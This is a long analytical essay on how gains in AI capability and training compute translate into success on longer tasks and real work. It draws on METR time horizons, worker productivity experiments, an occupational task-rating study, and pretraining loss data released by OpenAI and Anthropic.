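In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe new results that METR published in November 2026, which include much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a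 year.

### Why a little more reliability goes a long way

A long task gives a model many chances to fail. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability q, and any mistake ruins the result. The success rate is then q^n, and the 50% horizon is the number of steps at which q^n equals one-half:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(q)

For a reliable model, this is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon.

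| Success per step | Success on a 100-step task | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 34 steps | 11 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 99.75% | 78% | 277 steps | 89 steps |

The last improvement in the table adds only a quarter of a percentage point to the success rate per step, which a test of single steps would barely detect, but it adds 139 steps to the horizon. The same compounding makes scores jump when every token of an answer has to be right, except that task length keeps growing after a score would level off.

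Real agents can also notice mistakes and correct them. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors in time, only 0.1% of steps cause lasting damage, and the horizon rises from 69 steps to almost 700. A developer can therefore lengthen the horizon by training a model to check its work, even if the model makes as many mistakes as before.

### Ord's constant failure rate

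In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of this mechanism as an explanation of METR's results. Human working time replaces the number of steps, and an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of a task. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

An AI model with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed on a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. Under this pattern, the 50% horizon also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, or 39 minutes here, and the 99% horizon is less than 2 minutes.

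Ord's proposal uses only one adjustable number per AI model, and it captures the general pattern that success falls as tasks get longer and that high reliability is possible only on much shorter ones. However, it predicts results on individual tasks poorly. METR examined how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. If the failure rate were constant, GPT-5 would pass between 40% and 63% of its attempts at each task, and six attempts at the same task would all pass or all fail at most 7% of the time. Instead, GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed every attempt at another third.

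Failures therefore depend much more on the task than on chance errors during an attempt. Perhaps some tasks include a step that a given AI model can't do, while others of the same length have only steps it does easily. Ord's model can account for this if each task has its own failure rate, but average success then falls more slowly with length than a single half-life predicts, because the AI still succeeds at easier tasks at lengths where it fails most of the harder ones.

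Human time also tracks difficulty unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and compared the estimates with human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, although a constant failure rate per minute would make a 30-minute task 15 times as risky as a 2-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of length.

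Because of the flat stretch, a model needs much less extra capability to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in task length between GPT-4 and o1 was therefore easy conversion, where a modest capability gain made a large difference. This doesn't explain the growth since then, which took place above 30 minutes.

### Task length per tenfold increase in compute

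An informal analysis posted online in 2025 plotted METR's horizons against Epoch AI's compute estimates. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about a fivefold increase in task length (10^0.694). Its author warned that this included the effect of better methods. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, for instance, was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but had a much longer horizon. When the author kept only four of OpenAI's GPT models, the multiplier fell to 3.2 (10^0.509). The author later judged the data no longer relevant, because horizons had begun growing faster when reasoning models arrived and there were no accurate compute figures for the leading ones.

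Whitfill and colleagues separated compute from methods with a simple model. Horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, so

growth in horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic quality)

where γ is the percentage rise in horizon from a 1% rise in training compute. They assume that algorithms improve in proportion to the compute a company spends on experiments. From 2019 to 2025, both compute and time horizon grew at steady rates, and under these assumptions that is possible only if γ is constant. Each tenfold increase in training compute then multiplies the horizon by the same factor, 10^γ.

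If this is right, models built with the same methods should fall on a straight line when horizon and compute are both plotted on logarithmic scales, and the slope should be the same for every family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, but tested Llama directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after they adjusted for small models being trained on unusually large amounts of text for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times more training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

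The points levelled off somewhat at the top, and a curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better than the straight line. Because the data cover only two model families, Whitfill and colleagues don't treat this result as decisive. Forecasts depend heavily on which estimate is right. To get a model to complete tasks ten times longer, a developer would need 28 times more training compute under the first forum estimate, 92 times more under the estimate from GPT models, and 160 times more under the estimate from Llama and Qwen.

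The time horizon of OpenAI's models grew roughly tenfold for each tenfold increase in the company's total compute for training and experiments. On Whitfill's slope, larger training runs account for a factor of 2.8 of that growth. The remaining factor of about 3.5 would have come from better algorithms, which in Whitfill's model depend on the extra experiments.

### When research needs more than compute

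If compute is treated as the only input to research, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues tested a version in which researchers' labour also matters, and found that horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. But that version counts human staff, and their main model assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without a matching increase in compute.

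That assumption now looks doubtful. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026, and thezvi quotes its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute wasn't the cause. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

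Progress has also been faster than forecast. Whitfill and colleagues expected month-long tasks in 2029 if compute kept growing at its past rate, and in 2033 under OpenAI's own projections for compute. A working month is about four working weeks, or two doublings, so their seven-month doubling time implied week-long tasks around 2028, even if compute growth didn't slow. GPT-6 Astra reached week-long tasks in 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth in task length would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. If the reported doubling time of 3.6 months is right, growth hadn't slowed by November.

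### The whole split, from compute to task length

The ECI makes it possible to calculate the same multiplier in two parts. Time horizon and the index are related because longer tasks are usually harder. If doubling a task's human time raises its difficulty by d points on the ECI scale, a model needs d more points of capability to reach a 50% success rate on it. When the index launched, Epoch AI put d at about 5, so

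horizon multiplier per tenfold compute = 2^(ECI gain per tenfold compute / 5)

The average gain of about 10 points within the three Llama families would therefore make the horizon four times as long. This is between Whitfill's factor of 2.8 and the forum's factor of five. Most of the disagreement disappears when each direct estimate is compared with the ECI gain for similar models.

| Models compared | ECI points per tenfold compute | Horizon multiplier from the ECI rule | Direct estimate |
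|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 only | 7 | 2.6 | 2.8, from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 |
| Average of three Llama families | 10 | 4 | |
| All models, ignoring release date | 13 | 6 | 5, from the forum analysis |

The two routes agree fairly well within a family and across all models. The higher figures in the last row include the benefit of better methods. The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ECI and most of Whitfill and colleagues' horizons are both derived from benchmark scores.

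It matters whether the rule still holds, because an exponential conversion is sensitive to small changes in the number of points per doubling. If a doubling took 4 points instead of 5, the predicted multiplier would rise from 2.6 to 3.4 for Llama 3.1 and from 6 to 9.5 for all models.

The relationship of 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon seems to have held quite well through 2026. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two rates of progress at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates 14 ECI points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At 5 points per doubling, horizons should double every 4.3 or 3.7 months, close to the 3.6 months that Faisal reports.

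GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and GPT-6 Astra scores 166, a difference that the rule converts to 3.2 doublings of the horizon. GPT-5's horizon was between 2 and 3 hours, depending on the version of METR's tests, so the rule predicts 21 to 28 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Its reported horizon is a working week, or about 40 hours, which is less than one doubling above the prediction. This miss is small given that the interval for Opus 4.6 covered almost four doublings.

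Recent models thus seem to have needed slightly fewer than 5 points per doubling, perhaps 4. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found would suggest that they needed more than 5, since the models available when Epoch AI published the rule included some that had doubled their horizons between 2 and 30 minutes with only a small gain in points. METR's change of tasks may explain the difference, or the errors may be too large for the effect to be visible.

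### Horizons on real work

Naam argues that these charts badly overstate what AI can do outside tests. Using data the companies published, he estimates that the 80% horizon on real research work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google, and Naam thinks the gap is growing.

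OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete researchers' tasks without help, and its figures support the claim that time horizons on real work are much shorter.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are typical task lengths for the two groups, drawing METR's curve through each month's results gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about 18 times longer than the October figure. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's work doubled about every five months, which is fast but slower than on METR's tasks.

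At 80% success, the same curves give about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, hardly any progress. But this result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, because 16 minutes is far below the task lengths in the table. Ord's model with a single half-life doesn't fit, since it predicts that an agent that succeeds on 46% of the shorter tasks would succeed on only 21% of tasks twice as long. A mixture in which half the tasks have a half-life of 11 hours and the other half about 50 minutes would match the October rates exactly, and would give an 80% horizon of about 32 minutes instead of 16. Naam's qualitative point still holds, but the exact ratio of 33 is very uncertain.

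Some of the gap comes from how people count human time. METR's professionals know little about the project when they start, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knows the code could be much faster, up to tenfold by estimates Naam cites. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a tenfold correction would shrink the gap at 50% success from 18-fold to less than twofold, and Naam's gap at 80% from 33-fold to about threefold. The correction is probably smaller for many tasks, so tenfold is close to the most favourable case for the benchmark.

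Real work is also messier. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A program can score all of METR's tasks, none involves other people or agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and few penalize mistakes. Success also varied by kind of work at OpenAI, where agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. On the October curve, tasks would have to be almost 40 times longer for success to fall that much, although monitoring tasks may also be shorter.

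OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, according to the Russian report on the company's agents. If they now delegate harder work, the success rates understate progress. But they may never delegate tasks they expect agents to fail, which would make the agents look better than they are. The success rates in OpenAI's earlier data, for January to July, are even more generous to the agents, because more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

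METR has long rejected the reading of its chart that Naam criticizes. It says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do 8 hours of an experienced professional's work, and it expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also found that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. In the November update, METR added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Epoch AI got similar results on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and none met the standard for an employee.

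For forecasting, whether the gap is growing matters more than how large it is. If real-work horizons were always 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons, they would trail by five doublings, or about 18 months at the current pace. METR found similar growth rates in several other fields, though with very different horizons. But if real-work horizons double every five months and benchmark horizons every 3.6, the delay gets longer each year and no fixed correction will work. Seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, can't establish whether the gap is constant or growing.

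## Experiments and ratings with workers: what more compute does for real jobs

Companies buy AI models for what their staff can do with them, and tests of a model working alone don't measure that. An experiment can measure it by randomly assigning workers different models and comparing how fast and how well they work. The result is a total gain, as on a benchmark, except that a person also helps convert capability into success.

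### Translators with thirteen models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind, with 300 professional translators who worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one short text without AI and then five more, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Each text took about ten minutes without AI. Three experienced translators graded the results out of 7, and a grade of 6 or more earned a bonus, which gave participants a reason to be careful as well as quick.

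Translators without AI took 601 seconds per text on average, and those using a model took 414. Among translators using a model, each tenfold increase in its training compute was associated with 12.3% less time per text, a grade 0.25 points higher, and 16.1% higher earnings per minute, including bonuses.

The 12.3% saving comes from a linear fit, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts task time by 51 seconds. That can't continue for long on a task of a few minutes. When Merali fitted the logarithm of time instead, the saving was about 9%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 15%.

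Merali split the translators by their speed on the first text and found that more compute helped the slower half more. Each tenfold increase saved the slower half 21.1% of the overall average time per text, and the faster half 4.9%. The regression puts the slower half at about ten minutes per text and the faster half at about four, so the savings are closer to 15% and 9% of each group's own time. Slower translators still benefit more from a more capable model, but the gap is smaller than fourfold.

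The models covered just over two orders of magnitude of training compute. They also differed in age and developer, so random assignment doesn't separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, which has the same main title as the first paper, extended the design to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models and a group without AI. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average. In one, a manager had to correct an analyst's report on opening a textile factory in Greece, using two long International Monetary Fund documents. Participants earned $15 per task, and $30 if their work scored at least 5 out of 7.

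Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6% less time, but the estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 16% less time to 6% more, which is consistent with both the translation result and no effect.

Merali also divided the improvement between compute and other progress. Task time fell by about 8% with each later year of model release. Training compute grew roughly sixfold a year. At a 6% reduction in task time per tenfold increase in compute, that growth would explain a little over half of the yearly fall. Merali's headline split is 56% for compute and 44% for better algorithms and everything else, although the paper's discussion gives 58% and 42%.

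This split is much less certain than it looks. The interval for the compute effect is so wide that compute could explain none of the yearly gain or all of it. Two biases also shift the split in opposite directions. Merali didn't hold release date fixed when estimating the effect of compute, so that estimate includes some of the gain from better methods in newer models. But the yearly figure includes the people without AI, whom Merali entered as if they had a model from November 2022. Part of the 8% is therefore the benefit of having any AI, which the subtraction counts as other progress.

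The choice of measure matters even more for the overall effect of AI. Average earnings per minute, before bonuses, were 81% higher with a model than without, but the average time per task fell by only about two minutes, which could be due to chance. Average earnings per minute depend heavily on the fastest workers. Suppose two people take 10 and 50 minutes over a $15 task, and AI lets the faster one finish in 5. Their average earnings per minute rise by 83%, but their average time falls by 8%. Merali uses the 81% as the starting point for a forecast that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years, so that forecast seems too high even if the experiment is sound.

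AI helped much less with tasks that involved several steps in other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, than with analytical tasks. Models raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks and by $0.34 on multi-step ones. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the time taken by about 5% on analytical tasks and 7% on multi-step ones, but both estimates are very uncertain and don't show a similar gap. Participants used a plain chat window with few tools for the models, so the experiment is a poor guide to current agents, which can operate the software themselves.

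### When a person edits the model's work

For the analytical tasks, Merali also collected answers that 11 of the models produced on their own and had experts grade them in the same way. These grades, which can serve as a capability score, rose by 0.51 points per tenfold increase in compute. Grades for people working with a model changed by an estimated -0.03 points (95% interval -0.33 to 0.27). In this experiment, an extra point of model capability therefore added roughly nothing to the quality of the finished work.

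| | Model alone | Person with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5 to 6 | about 4.3 |

People without AI averaged a grade of 3.5. Participants with AI improved the drafts of weak models but made those of strong models worse, even though a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay. Merali concludes that people can improve a draft that is slightly better than their own work, but lower the quality of a much better one towards their own level. Many participants may instead never have seen such good drafts, because they wrote their own prompts and may have left out parts of the task.

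The translators' grades did rise with compute. Their gain of 0.25 points is just inside the interval for the later experiment, so the two results may not conflict. Translators may also recognise a good sentence more easily than managers recognise a good report.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, use a mathematical model to show how a worker's beliefs about an AI system can change the benefit of making it larger. The worker has limited time and chooses how much effort to put into each project. More effort makes that project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. When the system improves, a worker who judges it correctly spends less effort on each project and finishes more of them, so total output rises. A worker who overrates the AI reduces effort too much, and over some range a larger system lowers total output. A worker who underrates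 it keeps doing unnecessary work, so output rises more slowly than it could.

Merali's participants may have reworked good drafts because they underrated the AI, although in Qi and Wang's model extra effort never makes the result worse. People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment cited by Qi and Wang, experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools and afterwards still believed they had saved time.

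Human help can also improve the model's results. Anthropic (2026) analysed a sample of real use from November 2025, most of it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and estimated how success varied with the time a person would need for the same task.

| Setting | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| METR's tests | 2 hours |
| Requests through Anthropic's programming interface, mostly from businesses | about 3.5 hours |
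| Conversations on Claude.ai | about 19 hours |

Training compute was essentially the same in all three settings, so it can't explain the ninefold difference between the tests and the conversations. Anthropic suggests that users break complex tasks into smaller steps and help the model correct its course. This help probably accounts for less than the full factor of nine, because users also tend to bring tasks they expect to work, and Claude judged from the transcripts whether each task had succeeded. Still, a forecast of "task success" has to specify whether a person is involved, because that may change the conversion more than another tenfold increase in compute would change the capability.

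### Sixty thousand ratings of AI work

Merali's experiments cover only a few tasks each, while *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers thousands. The team, from the MIT FutureTech research group, started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. GPT-5 turned these tasks into concrete examples, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers. People with experience in the occupation then rated the answers, five for each example, without knowing that AI had written them. The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks.

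One five-minute task is to create three restaurant bills with different taxes on food and alcohol. A task that takes a week is to create a nine-month programme to train future managers at a manufacturing firm. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept it without edits. 60% of answers scored at least 7. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

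Mertens and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to the ratings:

log-odds of acceptance = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(human time in minutes)

The tenfold step in this formula is in task length, not training compute. For a task that takes people ten times longer, the log-odds of acceptance are 0.27 lower, a drop of about 6.6 percentage points from the average of 60%. The formula gives 65% for half-hour tasks and 59% for five-hour tasks. The slope on METR's tasks is about four times as steep.

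When the curve is this flat, a capability gain raises success on nearly all tasks at once. Among the best models of each quarter, the log-odds of acceptance rose by 0.41 a year. The table shows the effect of that gain on the study's estimates for spring 2024, and on a hypothetical curve that is four times as steep but has the same success rate in the middle.

| Human time | Flat curve, before and after | Steep curve, before and after |
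|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 67% to 75% | 88% to 92% |
| 2¾ hours | 57% to 66% | 57% to 66% |
| 120 hours | 44% to 54% | 15% to 21% |

On the flat curve, all the tasks are close enough to 50% that the conversion slope is near its maximum, so each gains 8 to 10 points. On the steep curve, only tasks in the middle gain that much. Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern a crashing wave, because affected workers would see AI go from almost always failing at their tasks to almost always succeeding within a short time. They call the flat pattern a rising tide.

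A flat curve also makes time horizon a misleading measure of progress. Because success falls so slowly with task length, the same 0.41 gain lets a model complete tasks about 22 times longer at the same success rate. This is why Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 months, faster than recent figures for METR's tasks, even though success at any given length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. They prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates.

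### Larger models and newer models

The study also compares models by size and by age, and the two comparisons give different patterns. Models with more than 100 billion parameters have a steeper curve than smaller ones, with a slope of −0.32 against −0.23. Their advantage is therefore greatest on short tasks. Models from 2025 and models from 2023–24 have almost the same slope, −0.27 and −0.28, so the newer ones are better by about the same amount at every length. The regressions give these differences in acceptance rates:

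| Human time | Gain from larger size | Gain from later release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9.6 points | 8.0 points |
| 1 hour | 8.6 points | 8.6 points |
| 8 hours | 7.0 points | 9.1 points |
| 40 hours | 5.6 points | 9.4 points |

Newer models in the study are also more often large, so some of the gain attributed to size may come from later release, and vice versa. But the contrast becomes stronger when the regression includes both. In that regression, larger size adds 0.38 to the log-odds on ten-minute tasks, and later release adds 0.28. On 40-hour tasks, size adds only 0.15, while later release adds 0.34.

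Model size adds 2.5 times as much log-odds of success on the ten-minute tasks as on the 40-hour ones, while later release adds slightly less on the short tasks than on the long. A single capability score can't easily explain this difference, because if size and later release both raised the same score, the ratio of short-task gains to long-task gains would be the same for both. Rescaling the score wouldn't remove the discrepancy. A difference in starting level wouldn't explain it either, since both comparisons cover about the same range of success rates.

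At least two kinds of capability therefore seem to be involved, which agrees with Cai and colleagues' finding of several separate skills in benchmark scores. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks require a model to combine many subtasks, and that doing this well may require additional training, such as reinforcement learning. Larger models of the same generation wouldn't necessarily have had more of that training, but newer ones often would.

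Forecasters therefore can't use a single conversion slope for a task across every source of progress. Someone who compared large and small models of one generation would conclude that extra capability does little for long tasks. They would then underestimate how well the next generation does on them, even if they predicted its average capability correctly.

None of these figures is a gain per tenfold increase in training compute. Model size is only a proxy for compute, which also depends on the amount of training text and on how many parameters the model uses for each token. Mertens and colleagues count all of a model's parameters, even though some models use only a few of them at a time. GPT-OSS-120B counts as large but uses about 5 billion parameters per token, while Llama 3.1-70B counts as small but uses all 70 billion, so each token of Llama's training text took about 14 times as much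 compute. Companies don't publish the sizes of many commercial models, so the grouping relies on estimates for those.

Compute grew over the same period, so release date isn't a clean measure of better methods either. The contrast shows that the tasks that benefit depend on the source of the improvement, but it doesn't show how much of either pattern more compute alone would produce.

### Dependent steps and the slope of the curve

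Mertens and colleagues offer an explanation of the slope based on dependent steps, all of which a model must complete without a fatal error for the result to be acceptable. Suppose the number of these steps, N, grows with human time, T, as follows:

N = N₀ × T^γ

A task ten times longer has ten times as many dependent steps if γ is 1, but only about twice as many if γ is 0.3. A report with ten separate sections takes about ten times as long to write as one section, but a mistake in the second section needn't make the seventh wrong.

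The number of dependent steps a model completes before its first fatal error varies between attempts, and an attempt succeeds if that number is at least N. If the logarithm of the number follows a logistic distribution with spread σ, the success rate follows the S-curve, and the log-odds fall by γ/σ for each tenfold increase in task length. The curve is steep for work in which each step depends on the last, and flat for work made up of loosely connected parts.

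This could explain why slopes differ between occupations. They range from −0.39 for personal care and service to values indistinguishable from zero in about half of the 22 job families. Legal work has the lowest success rate, just under 50%, but shows no clear decline as tasks get longer, so we can't tell from how hard an occupation's tasks are for AI how quickly success falls with length.

A more capable model completes more steps on average. In the formula, this raises the log-odds by the same amount at every length, as the study found for newer models. The formula can explain the larger models' steeper curve only if σ is also smaller for them, meaning that their results vary less around their typical result.

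The data can't confirm this, because the slope determines only the ratio of γ to σ. A flat curve may mean that longer office tasks have few extra dependent steps, or that success varies a lot for reasons unrelated to length, including disagreement among the people who judge it.

### Limits of the ratings

The selection of tasks favours AI. GPT-4 first removed tasks on which it predicted a language model would save less than 10% of the time, leaving 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote examples that a model could complete in text alone, with all the information needed in the prompt. In a real job, someone often has to find that information in emails, files and conversations. The study requires that nobody edit the answer, but much of the preparation a worker would normally do was already done. In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray quotes Mertens's own warning that the success rates don't mean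 the same share of tasks "can or should be automated today".

The examples were also short, at about 150 words at most, and models had to answer in no more than 700 words, even when the task would take a person a week. Mertens and colleagues point out that the answer limit could hurt performance on long tasks, which would make the curve steeper. But raters may have accepted a good outline where a manager would expect the finished product, which would make the curve flatter.

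The raters estimated how long each task takes, most of them after reading the AI's answers. Random errors in these estimates flatten the curve because they mix short tasks with long ones. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical error would have to be 5.5-fold to flatten a slope as steep as METR's into theirs, which they consider implausible.

Their calculation covers only errors in task length, but mistaken ratings also flatten the curve. If raters misjudged one answer in five, a true fall in success from 80% to 40% would appear as a fall from 68% to 44%. One person rated all five answers to an example and also estimated its length, so a lenient rater could make a whole example look easy. Moderate errors of both kinds could explain a good part of the difference from METR, though probably not all of it.

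Raters' standards also affect the comparison between models. If raters accept a long report because it reads well, without checking its figures, newer models may score higher on long tasks partly because they write more convincingly. The study limited this risk by using raters who knew the work, but they judged only the text. Nobody used the training programme or presented the slides, so the ratings don't measure how often an acceptable answer would have worked.

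## Records from inside the laboratories: equal loss, unequal ability

Mertens and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning had helped newer models with long tasks, but they couldn't check because companies rarely publish training details. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released records of their models' pretraining loss. Developers can measure this loss before reinforcement learning begins, so comparing it with a finished model's test scores shows roughly how much each stage of training contributed.

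### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the test loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes this code as a fixed snapshot that the models did not see in training.

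Each figure is a log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual next token. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
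| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |

These seemingly small differences compound over many tokens. A typical 100-token passage is about ten billion times as probable under the 2026 model as under GPT-3.5.

Pachocki argues that loss measures the common base of a model's abilities. In his account, a developer trains a model to predict a very large body of text, then uses prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to bring out the base model's latent abilities. New abilities therefore come mainly from better prediction. Loss can also track progress for longer than benchmarks, because GPT-4 largely saturated the tests people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

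Pachocki writes that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, so the right-hand column of the table records what happened and couldn't have been used as a forecast. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that loss and mathematical ability improved over the same years as nearly everything else about the models. The series alone isn't enough to establish that the lower loss caused the mathematical results.

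Pachocki acknowledges four limits of loss as a measure. It has no direct link to any task people care about, and it is hard to compare between companies because they use different test texts and training data. It also leaves out advances made after pretraining, most notably step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. Nobody knows the floor, which is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor of this code. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, with each small improvement bringing a larger gain in intelligence.

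Microsoft can compare its MAI-2 base model with the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested MAI-2 on the same code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the OpenAI model. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte instead.

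### Models with the same loss and different scores

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with the company's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But when he compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, he found models with almost the same loss and very different scores. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures.

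| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The index scores are on one scale, but Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public can use them, which probably favours Claude. The scores also aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's published ones, because Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal (reference page, *Epoch AI*). Earlier rules of thumb, such as 5 points per doubling of time horizon, may therefore not apply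 to these scores.

To split these gains, we need to know how many index points a given fall in loss adds when later training stays the same. For OpenAI, we can estimate this roughly by comparing GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, since neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower and its score is 10 points higher, which is about 0.36 points for each 0.001 fall in loss.

For Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 make a better pair, because they went through later training in the same batch. Opus has a loss of 0.243 and a score of 177.4, and Fable has a loss of 0.237 and a score of 179.4. The score therefore rises by about 0.33 points for each 0.001 drop in loss, in Anthropic's units of loss. The next table applies each company's rate to its own models.

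| Comparison | Fall in loss | Rise in index | Explained by loss | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 0 | 15.5 | 0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 0.002 | 22 | 0.7 | 21.3 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 to Anthropic's November internal model | 0.025 | 16.4 | 8 | 8 |

Loss explains about 3% of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Each rate comes from a single pair of models, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but this makes little difference for the first three rows. If the fall of 0.002 had caused the whole 22-point gain, each 0.001 would be worth 11 points, and GPT-4.5 should have scored 435. Rounding also matters little, because the true fall in loss from GPT-4o to o3 could be from 0.001 to 0.003, which is worth about 1 point at most.

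o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss, which by itself should have put it about 9 points behind. Later training and longer reasoning must therefore have added about 21 points.

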